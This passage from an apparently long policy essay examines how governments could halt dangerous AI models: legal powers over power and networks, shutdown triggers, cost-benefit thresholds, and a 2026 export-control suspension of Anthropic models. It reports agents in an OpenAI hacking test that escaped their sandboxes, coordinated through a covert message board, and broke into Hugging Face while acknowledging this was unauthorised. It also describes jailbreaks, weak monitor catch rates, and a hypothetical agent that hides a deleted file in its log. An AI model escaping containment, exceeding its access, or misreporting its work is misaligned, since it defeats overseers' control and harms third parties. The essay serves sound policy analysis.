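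An operator might refuse because its contract promises uninterrupted power, or because it does not believe the warning. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to compel it is through the courts. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Before that, officials have to find the building, choose a legal ground and gather convincing evidence, some of which the agent may have falsified. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports the white paper's concern that an agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

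### Cutting the network

For a single data centre, cutting the internet connection is in several ways a better measure than cutting the electricity. The model keeps running but can't reach anything outside, so an agent can't send emails, move money or log in to a hospital's computers. Disconnection works even if the facility has backup power, and investigators can still examine the running system and its logs, which they might lose by switching everything off.

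The operator can disconnect a data centre from the network by unplugging the fibres that enter the building or shutting off the equipment they connect to. If the operator won't cooperate, officials have to go to the companies at the other end, including long-distance carriers and internet exchanges, where many networks connect to one another. A large facility has several connections so that one cut cable doesn't take it offline. Officials need a complete list of these connections, because the agent could still communicate through any link they miss, such as a private cable to another data centre or a mobile connection for remote maintenance.

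Blocking internet addresses is less disruptive than unplugging cables, but an agent can evade it by sending its traffic through computers it controls elsewhere. None of these measures affects a copy of the agent that is already outside the data centre, or a program it has planted in another organisation's systems.

### Why a data centre keeps running without the grid

Data centres are built to keep running through a power cut. Batteries take over within a fraction of a second, which gives diesel or gas generators time to start. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic region, has had at least four such events since 2024.

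On the morning of 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia out of service. The grid's protective equipment isolated the fault as intended, but data centres disconnected themselves and switched to backup generation, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. About 3,800 megawatts of demand left the grid, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation to PJM's operating committee, called it the largest transfer of demand to backup generation that PJM had experienced. Wharton thought the likely cause was the way the data centres' equipment responds to brief voltage disturbances, and listed similar events in July 2024 and February 2025.

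NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reviewed the July 2024 loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. According to Power Magazine, the data centres' own equipment switched them to backup power, and most of the lasting loss came at the third dip in voltage. Systems inside the data centres count disturbances and typically make the switch after three within a minute. The data centres then stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand, which took hours in this case.

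Backup power can last much longer. After a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in summer 2025, nearby data centres ran on backup power for "several days", The BayNet reports, citing the state's Department of Environmental Quality. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators* describes the same sites as relying on diesel. With enough fuel deliveries, a site could run even longer.

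Everybody wanted the data centres to keep working in these accidents, so they don't show what would happen if police turned away fuel lorries. But they do show that a utility can't stop a model simply by disconnecting a building, and that an agent might have days to respond. Disconnecting several large sites at once could also endanger the supply to everyone else. PJM says that the sudden loss of demand in July 2026 made voltage and frequency spike across its system. Grid operators would therefore want to stagger the disconnections.

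Officials may lack authority over the generators. One Virginia data centre ran its generators for almost 24 hours after a power failure. When residents complained, the head of the state's environmental department replied that the department had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions", according to Northern Virginia Magazine. The department also does not know how many generators are running at any time. Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that facilities need not notify it.

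Some data centres may soon have no grid connection to cut. RTO Insider describes plans for sites that run entirely on their own gas turbines, solar panels, batteries or reactors. It also reports that Senator Cotton, co-author of the chip bill, has proposed exempting large off-grid users from federal electricity regulation. To stop a model at such a site, a regulator would have to act through the site's owner.

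### US powers written for other emergencies

Several American laws let officials take control of networks or electricity in a crisis. Congress wrote them for wars, shortages and attacks on the grid, and their wording makes them awkward to use against an AI model.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the broadest power over networks. The President can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency, but can close facilities for wire communication only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress added the wire provision in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when the wires carried telephone calls and telegrams.

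A data centre's traffic travels mainly by fibre-optic cable, which probably falls under the stricter rule for wires. If a foreign state had released the agent, a President could plausibly proclaim a threat of war. If an American firm had lost control of its own product, as in the white paper's example, that claim would be much harder to defend. It is also unclear whether a data centre is itself a facility for wire communication or is only connected to one. A President willing to stretch the wording could act quickly and leave the legal argument for later, since the section does not require a prior hearing. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers to compel network disconnection as ill-suited, untested or both.

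The best-known emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. It allows the Energy Secretary to order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity. The Secretary can use it in wartime or in an emergency caused by a surge in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". That last phrase might be wide enough to include a dangerous AI, but the section is about getting electricity to people who need it and does not mention disconnecting a customer to stop what the customer is doing.

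The government's recent use of its electricity powers falls far short of a kill switch. During a winter storm in January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised PJM, Duke Energy and the Texas grid operator to tell data centres to turn on their backup generators (Fortune, 2026). *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) describes similar instructions from the department to East Coast data centres in July. *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026) treats such orders as a recurring feature of hot weather. In each case the government wanted the data centres off the grid so that households could have the electricity, but the data centres could keep their computers running.

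Section 215A of the same Act, which Congress added in 2015, comes closer. If the President declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can order the emergency measures needed to protect or restore critical parts of the grid. The definition of such an emergency covers malicious electronic attacks, physical attacks and solar storms. The Secretary can issue these orders to owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure without a hearing.

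If the agent in the white paper's example used its access to utilities to attack the grid, section 215A might justify disconnecting the data centre it ran in. The government would have to argue that an attack can be malicious even if nobody directed the machine that carried it out. It might also argue that a data centre is a "user" of critical infrastructure and so must switch off its generators, but that argument seems weak because generators isolated from the grid do not threaten it. The section would be little help if the agent stole from hospitals without attacking the grid.

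State law and the grid operators' own rules don't supply the missing authority. A Reuters report quoted on Slashdot describes a PJM proposal to make large users cut their demand or switch to backup power before households lose electricity. PJM said it did not currently have the authority to curtail power to data centres itself.

Texas has gone further with a recent state law that sets out when the grid operator can disconnect large users such as data centres, according to the Engineering Ethics Blog, which draws on an Associated Press report. The Spokesman-Review traces the law to a forecast that electricity demand in the state could double in six years. It also mentions the deadly storm of 2021, when millions of Texans lost heat while industrial plants stayed on. The law at least establishes that an official can cut off a data centre, and it gives the parties a reason to install the necessary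 switches and agree on who to call. But it allows disconnection only for reasons related to electricity supply, and a data centre disconnected under it can still start its generators.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. An attack on the grid might be an exception, and a determined President could act first and defend the decision in court afterwards. For less extreme cases, their conclusion seems right. They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how the decision would be carried out. A new law that named a responsible official but left the generators, network connections and court procedures unchanged would not solve this problem.

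### If the model has spread around the world

Everything so far assumes that the model runs in a small number of places. RAND has looked at what might happen if it does not. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Elika Somani and colleagues, treats loss of control as an emergency for which governments should prepare. Colgan and colleagues take their definition from it.

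In a separate RAND exercise, participants played members of the US National Security Council during a major cyberattack. About a week of game time passed before they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive, spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. The designers chose this delay, so it isn't a forecast. But it illustrates how a government could spend days responding to what it believed was a human enemy, with no reason to look for a data centre to switch off.

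*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the costly cases, its framework includes dividing networks into isolated parts, denying the system computing power and shutting down infrastructure. If control cannot be regained, those measures come too late, and only earlier investment in making society harder to attack would help.

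*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), covers the most drastic options. It considers three that the United States could conceivably use alone, quickly and worldwide against an AI that threatened humanity or the survival of the government: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI systems designed to fight the rogue one. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

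Nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude could produce an electromagnetic pulse intended to burn out the electronics below. Vermeer estimates that one detonation produces a strong enough field over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, some 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations, spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover. The chips might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to about a tenth, and large computing facilities may be better shielded than most buildings. The pulse might do more damage to power lines than to chips, and people would need those lines at least as much as the AI did. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

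To shut down the internet, a government could tamper with the protocols that direct traffic between networks, disrupt the domain name system that translates web addresses, or physically disconnect important cables and equipment. This might slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. Vermeer doubts that a shutdown would work completely, because the internet has many alternative routes and many owners in different countries. A shutdown would also cut off hospitals, banks and emergency services, as well as the engineers trying to remove the AI.

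The last option is to release specialised AI against the rogue system, either "digital vermin" that compete with it for computing power or a "hunter/killer" that finds and destroys copies of it. These would cause less collateral damage if they worked, but they are speculative, and their operators might lose control of them too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on coordinating with one another before a crisis.

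## What should count as grounds for a shutdown

A trigger is the event or finding that permits someone to decide that a model has become dangerous enough to stop. American lawmakers have drafted triggers in two ways. The AI Kill Switch Act lists things that must already have gone wrong, while California's recommendations would let officials act on what they have good reason to expect.

### The proposed triggers

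The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines four "covered incidents", any of which would permit an order:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- conduct that the model's developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
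- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a model disobeying instructions where critical infrastructure is at stake, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting its monitoring, or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Among the triggers, only the one for deaths and damage requires harm, so a model that had hidden something from its monitor would qualify even if it had hurt nobody.

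The wording is a bigger obstacle when the danger comes from a model's users. Suppose a developer discovers that a released model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The model has not concealed anything or resisted anyone, so officials might have to wait until someone used it to kill. Financial harm raises a similar problem. An agent that cost its victims $1 million an hour would take about four days to reach the $100 million threshold, and adding up the losses would take longer.

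Other parts of the bill deal with risks before an incident happens. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that they or the Secretary consider likely to cause a covered incident. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. But these provisions cover what companies must be able to do, and the emergency power to make them do it begins only after an incident.

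California's November 2026 report would require a credible reason to expect an imminent catastrophe or a major loss of control. Officials could therefore act on the pathogen discovery before anyone used it. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by the Lost Coast Outpost, adds the condition that the company refuses to contain its own system.

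The SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress outlined the day after California released its report, would also address future harm by letting the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that both this phrase and California's "emergency" rely on judgment and don't specify what evidence would meet them. The article also describes a revised FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, that would add civil penalties for near misses and require companies to report more incidents, including deception by models.

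A list of events that justify a shutdown doesn't remove the need for judgment. Somebody still has to decide whether a model "concealed" something or merely left it out. The advantage of a list is that a court can later check whether a listed event happened, which is much easier than checking whether a catastrophe that never came was imminent.

### What "loss of control" means

Both the federal bill and California's report rely on the phrase "loss of control", which has no settled meaning. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of it.

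The bill's definition is very broad. It would cover a model that pursued an unintended goal for one minute before its developer stopped it. The definition that Gruetzemacher takes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report is much narrower. It requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, so the one-minute lapse wouldn't count. But if a government waited for an incident to meet this definition, a shutdown order might no longer work.

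Grounds for a shutdown could be tied to a scale of severity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out numbered levels. At level 5, control mechanisms have broken down, corrective measures don't work and few options for containment remain. According to the report, loss of control is likely to emerge gradually, which would give officials time to respond in steps, such as throttling a model at a low level and suspending it at a higher one.

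The levels are hard to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) listed metrics for loss of control among the tools that do not yet exist. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response.

### The Hugging Face incident

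The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of these definitions, because OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its staff knew and when.

The trouble began in May, during training, when agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note to 12 May, when an agent asked whether any others had a file it needed. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet from environments where OpenAI had not allowed it. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know how significant it was.

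OpenAI missed a clear chance to intervene on 27 June. A security tool detected agents probing the company's research network, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. They also saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' heavy use knocked the service offline. OpenAI removed the access the agents had gained, closed the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

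Agents got out again the next day through another flaw. Many were stuck on tasks that might have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They found passwords and keys that its users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its production systems and obtained more credentials and some private data. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed that against the goal of finding a solution.

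Most of the agents had already worked out the correct answers to their tasks from the test's public code. They kept going because the published version of the test also checked how a model had found its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, with the help of AI tools that sort security alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When it announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still did not know whose model was responsible. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff used an open-weight model on the company's own servers instead.

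OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July about suspicious activity in the company's systems and began stopping the tests. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. An internal research prototype had driven most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the prototype and that it has since deactivated and encrypted it. In November, California's attorney general sued the company over cyberattacks by its agents.

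A government shutdown power would probably not have ended the attack sooner, because until 20 July nobody knew which company to send an order to. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had evidence that could have prevented the attack, but the people looking at it did not think it justified stopping a test.

### Does a test still count as a test after the model escapes?

The BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that the sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in light of this incident. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) quotes the bill's lead sponsor, Ted Lieu, citing the attack. But the bill text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, and it fits the incident badly.

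The main problem is that an event counts as a covered incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since without it a developer would have to report an incident whenever a test made the system misbehave.

OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied because its agents attacked Hugging Face in order to pass a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's production servers were not part of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Because a controlled environment is one of the features that distinguish red-teaming from structured testing in general, a lawyer could argue that a test remains structured after its containment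 fails. A court might reject that reading because it would defeat the bill's purpose, but officials would not want to have that argument during an attack.

The bill's second gap is that it applies to companies that make "such technology" available to third parties, and nobody outside OpenAI could use the prototype. The bill might still cover it because OpenAI sells other models of the same general kind, but the wording is unclear. DW noted that companies' voluntary agreements to show new models to the government before release would not have stopped a model in testing either.

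If the bill did apply, officials would probably need the loss-of-control trigger, because nobody died and the limited data taken makes $100 million in damage unlikely. OpenAI could reply that passing the test was the goal it had set and that only the method was unintended. That defence is weaker for the agents that abandoned their own tasks to collect access and credentials for the group.

Congress could fix the exclusion by having it end as soon as a model affects a system whose owner has not agreed to the test, which would keep ordinary red-teaming exempt. The gap matters because escapes from test environments are no longer rare. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents of models leaving test environments and exploiting flaws on outside platforms. The long-running internal model that OpenAI paused had also escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing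 site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

California's standard would probably have covered the attack once it was under way, if OpenAI had refused to act. It probably would not have permitted an order on 27 June, because staff who could see the evidence did not expect a serious incident, let alone a catastrophe.

### Four more cases

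Suppose someone publishes a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it write attack software. On a narrow reading of the federal bill, no covered incident has occurred, because the model is pursuing its user's goal and has caused no damage. On a broad reading, the model is disobeying its developer in a high-stakes setting, which is one of the bill's examples of lost control, so a great many successful jailbreaks would be grounds for an order. Under California's standard, officials would have to ask who has the prompt and how much it helps them. In June 2026, the US government took two models offline over a jailbreak, using an export law that requires neither the federal bill's trigger nor California's.

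**An ordinary software fault.** A bank's payment agent has a bug that sends some transfers twice, and customers lose $100 million before anyone notices. This unintended loss meets the bill's damage trigger, even though the model isn't resisting anyone and a programmer could fix the bug in an afternoon. The bill requires any order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which here should mean pausing the bank's agent and leaving the underlying model alone. California's standard would probably not apply, because a bug the bank has already found is not an imminent catastrophe.

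If a thief copies a model's weights and runs them elsewhere, the bill's triggers might not apply, because the bill covers a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights but does not mention a person who does so. California's standard might allow a shutdown order, since a criminal group having an unrestricted model could be a credible reason to expect a catastrophe. But shutting down the developer's service would cut off its customers and leave the thief's copy running.

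**A model that hides an error.** A coding agent deletes a customer's file by mistake, then writes in its activity log that everything went well. This could count as concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism, which is a covered incident however small the loss. If so, the government could use the same legal power over a deleted file as over ten deaths. Concealment is serious because a model that deceives its monitors could also hide something much worse. Even so, a single false log entry is better grounds for an investigation than for a shutdown. California's standard would require evidence that the deception was part of something bigger.

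These cases suggest that a trigger can establish that officials may act, but not whether a shutdown would do more good than harm.

### Weighing a shutdown against its cost

One way to make that comparison is to estimate expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the harm it would cause, *r* the share of that harm a shutdown would avert, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. A shutdown is worth its cost when

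*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose officials suspect that criminals are using a hosted model to prepare an attack that would cause $10 billion in harm. Shutting the model down would avert only half of that harm, because the criminals already have some of what they need. It would also cost the model's other users $200 million in lost work. If the danger is real, the shutdown saves $5 billion. The $200 million is 4% of that, so officials should shut the model down if they think the probability of danger is above 4%, which means they should sometimes act on a suspicion that is probably wrong.

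Suppose instead that the criminals could easily switch to another model, so a shutdown would avert only 5% of the harm. The shutdown would then save at most $500 million, and the threshold would rise to 40%.

| Situation | *L* | *r* | *C* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The criminals depend heavily on this model | $10 billion | 0.5 | $200 million | 4% |
| They can switch to another model | $10 billion | 0.05 | $200 million | 40% |
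| Hospitals and banks also depend heavily on it | $10 billion | 0.5 | $2 billion | 40% |
| The planned attack is much smaller | $300 million | 0.5 | $200 million | Never |
| Officials can suspend only the criminals' account | $10 billion | 0.4 | $2 million | 0.05% |

Disputes about shutdowns are often about *r*. Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that before restricting an American hosted model, the government should show that the dangerous capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. If it is, a restriction brings no security benefit and pushes users towards models that no American official can switch off. This argument is strong when the other models are equally good and easy to obtain, but weaker when switching would take criminals weeks, because a delay can be enough to prevent an attack.

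The rule can mislead officials who consider only one option. In the first example, a full shutdown is worthwhile at any probability above 4%. But if suspending one account would avert 40% of the harm for $2 million, the full shutdown averts only another 10%, or $1 billion, for an extra $198 million. The full shutdown is then better than the suspension only if the probability is above about 20%. Maldonado similarly argues for trying narrower remedies first, such as giving the company a fixed period to repair its safeguards.

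Officials can also wait and investigate. Suppose the probability of danger is 10%, and an immediate shutdown has an expected benefit of $500 million and costs $200 million, for an expected net gain of $300 million. If officials could learn the truth within a day, they would pay for a shutdown only if the danger was real, which would reduce the expected cost to $20 million. If the delay reduced the share of harm averted from 50% to 40%, waiting would be better, with an expected net gain of $380 million. If the share fell to 30%, the gain from waiting would be only $280 million, and officials should shut the model down immediately.

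The biggest weakness is that nobody knows the right numbers. Too few incidents have occurred to estimate *p* with any confidence, and very large values of *L* outweigh everything else. If an official claims that a model could cause $10 trillion in harm, the threshold in the first example falls to one in 25,000, and almost any suspicion would justify a shutdown. An official who wanted to stop a model for some other reason would only have to describe a terrible enough outcome.

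The rule also ignores who bears the loss. A $200 million loss spread across thousands of offices is different from the same loss at hospitals that have to delay treatment. And the rule treats each shutdown as a separate event, although companies and customers would learn from earlier ones. Maldonado expects cautious buyers to split their work among several suppliers and hesitate to use the best American models in critical operations. She adds that companies may report fewer weaknesses if doing so gets their models recalled.

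### False alarms and missed dangers

The International AI Safety Report says that measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave no time to act (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

Better monitoring would help, but current systems miss a lot. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Because the attacks were designed for the test, the results don't measure how often the system would miss real misbehaviour, but they do show that a lack of alerts is weak evidence of safety.

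An alarm can be weak evidence too, because real dangers are rare. Suppose two of 2,000 suspicious cases are dangerous. A monitor catches one of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of the harmless cases, or about 20. Only one of its 21 alarms is real, so the chance of danger after an alarm is just under 5%.

That is still above the 4% threshold in the first example. Shutting the model down after every alarm would cost $4.2 billion and save $5 billion, while the case the monitor missed would cause $10 billion of damage. In practice, no government could shut down a widely used model 20 times by mistake. Customers would leave, and officials would stop believing the monitor long before the real alarm came. A stricter monitor would raise fewer false alarms but might miss both dangerous cases.

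The threshold should be low for reversible steps that cause little disruption and high for a full shutdown. The Bureau of AI recommends that organisations decide in advance which observable events should lead them to escalate an incident to senior staff and then to outside authorities. Its examples include deceptive outputs and a model acting outside its test environment.

OpenAI's agents had done the latter by late May. Stopping the ExploitGym run on 27 June would have delayed some test results and disrupted no customers. If the delay had cost $1 million and stopping the run could have prevented $50 million of a possible $100 million in harm, a 2% chance of that harm would have been enough to justify stopping it.

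## Ordering a suspension under existing US law: the June 2026 case

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to act against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As far as is publicly known, neither model had escaped, deceived a monitor or harmed anyone. Congress wrote export law to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals, and according to Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

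### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. A serious flaw in Fable's safeguards could therefore give the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those organisations.

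Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of the safeguards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about the flaw. It also cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross held calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

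The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

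The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Checking passports would not have been enough, because export rules treat lawful permanent residents of the United States like citizens. Anthropic would also have needed to know its users' immigration status.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

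The Commerce Department declined to comment, so the fullest version of the government's case came from David Sacks, who had previously led AI policy at the White House. In his account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated a jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. Sacks also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

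Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

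Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

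If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost none of the harm this finding could cause, since an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried about what else the technique would get Fable 5 to do. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model, and only safeguards separate Fable 5 from those abilities. A small hole in Fable's safeguards is therefore more worrying than the same hole in a weaker model's. Officials have not published evidence that the hole was bigger than Anthropic described.

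Anthropic explains the gap by how it sets its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests. They block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A minor jailbreak gets past the block on requests in that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic says all the reported Fable 5 jailbreaks are minor.

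Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, but it might score high on ease of use if it needed little more than a request to fix some code. In June, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to weigh these two measures against each other.

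They also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. Neither of the company's posts mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model, but the reported calls with Amodei make it plausible that officials asked for something. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House put this question and eleven others to Lutnick in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked whether the worrying capability was unique to these models and whether the department had tested others against the same standard.

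Some critics saw the order as political punishment, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," said the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

### How the models came back

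Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides then talked daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a partial return. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, which lifted the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that the exemption covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline.

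Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", the risk that they would reach the wrong users. Anthropic announced the decision the same day and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the public lost access.

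Lutnick's post removed the licence requirement without setting conditions, but Anthropic had already changed its product by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It says these promises combine existing work with new proposals. An official who thought Anthropic had broken its promises could not easily enforce them in court but could send another letter.

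The strength of the original safeguards remains in dispute. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the original safeguards, whose failure had apparently prompted the order.

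OpenAI restricted a model during the same weeks without any known order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Semafor reports that OpenAI released it to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June. The request would have been hard to refuse after what had happened to Anthropic. Such a request also needs no statute and leaves a court little to review.

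### From a trade statute to a switched-off model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology under American jurisdiction. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls a type of product by adding its technical specifications to a public list, so every company selling it faces the same requirement.

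An "is informed" letter is much quicker. BIS uses it to tell one company confidentially that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The company must comply at once, and BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Commerce cited, and neither fits the case well. One is a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick barred foreign nationals from every country and did not name a military-intelligence use. The other is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The four House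 members asked whether Commerce had first completed the interagency consultation and public notice that they said this section requires.

To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce also needed the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, if an American company "releases" controlled technology or source code to a French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa, the release counts as an export to France. But it is not obvious that Anthropic releases controlled technology or source code to her when she types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer.

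### Weights, outputs or any access

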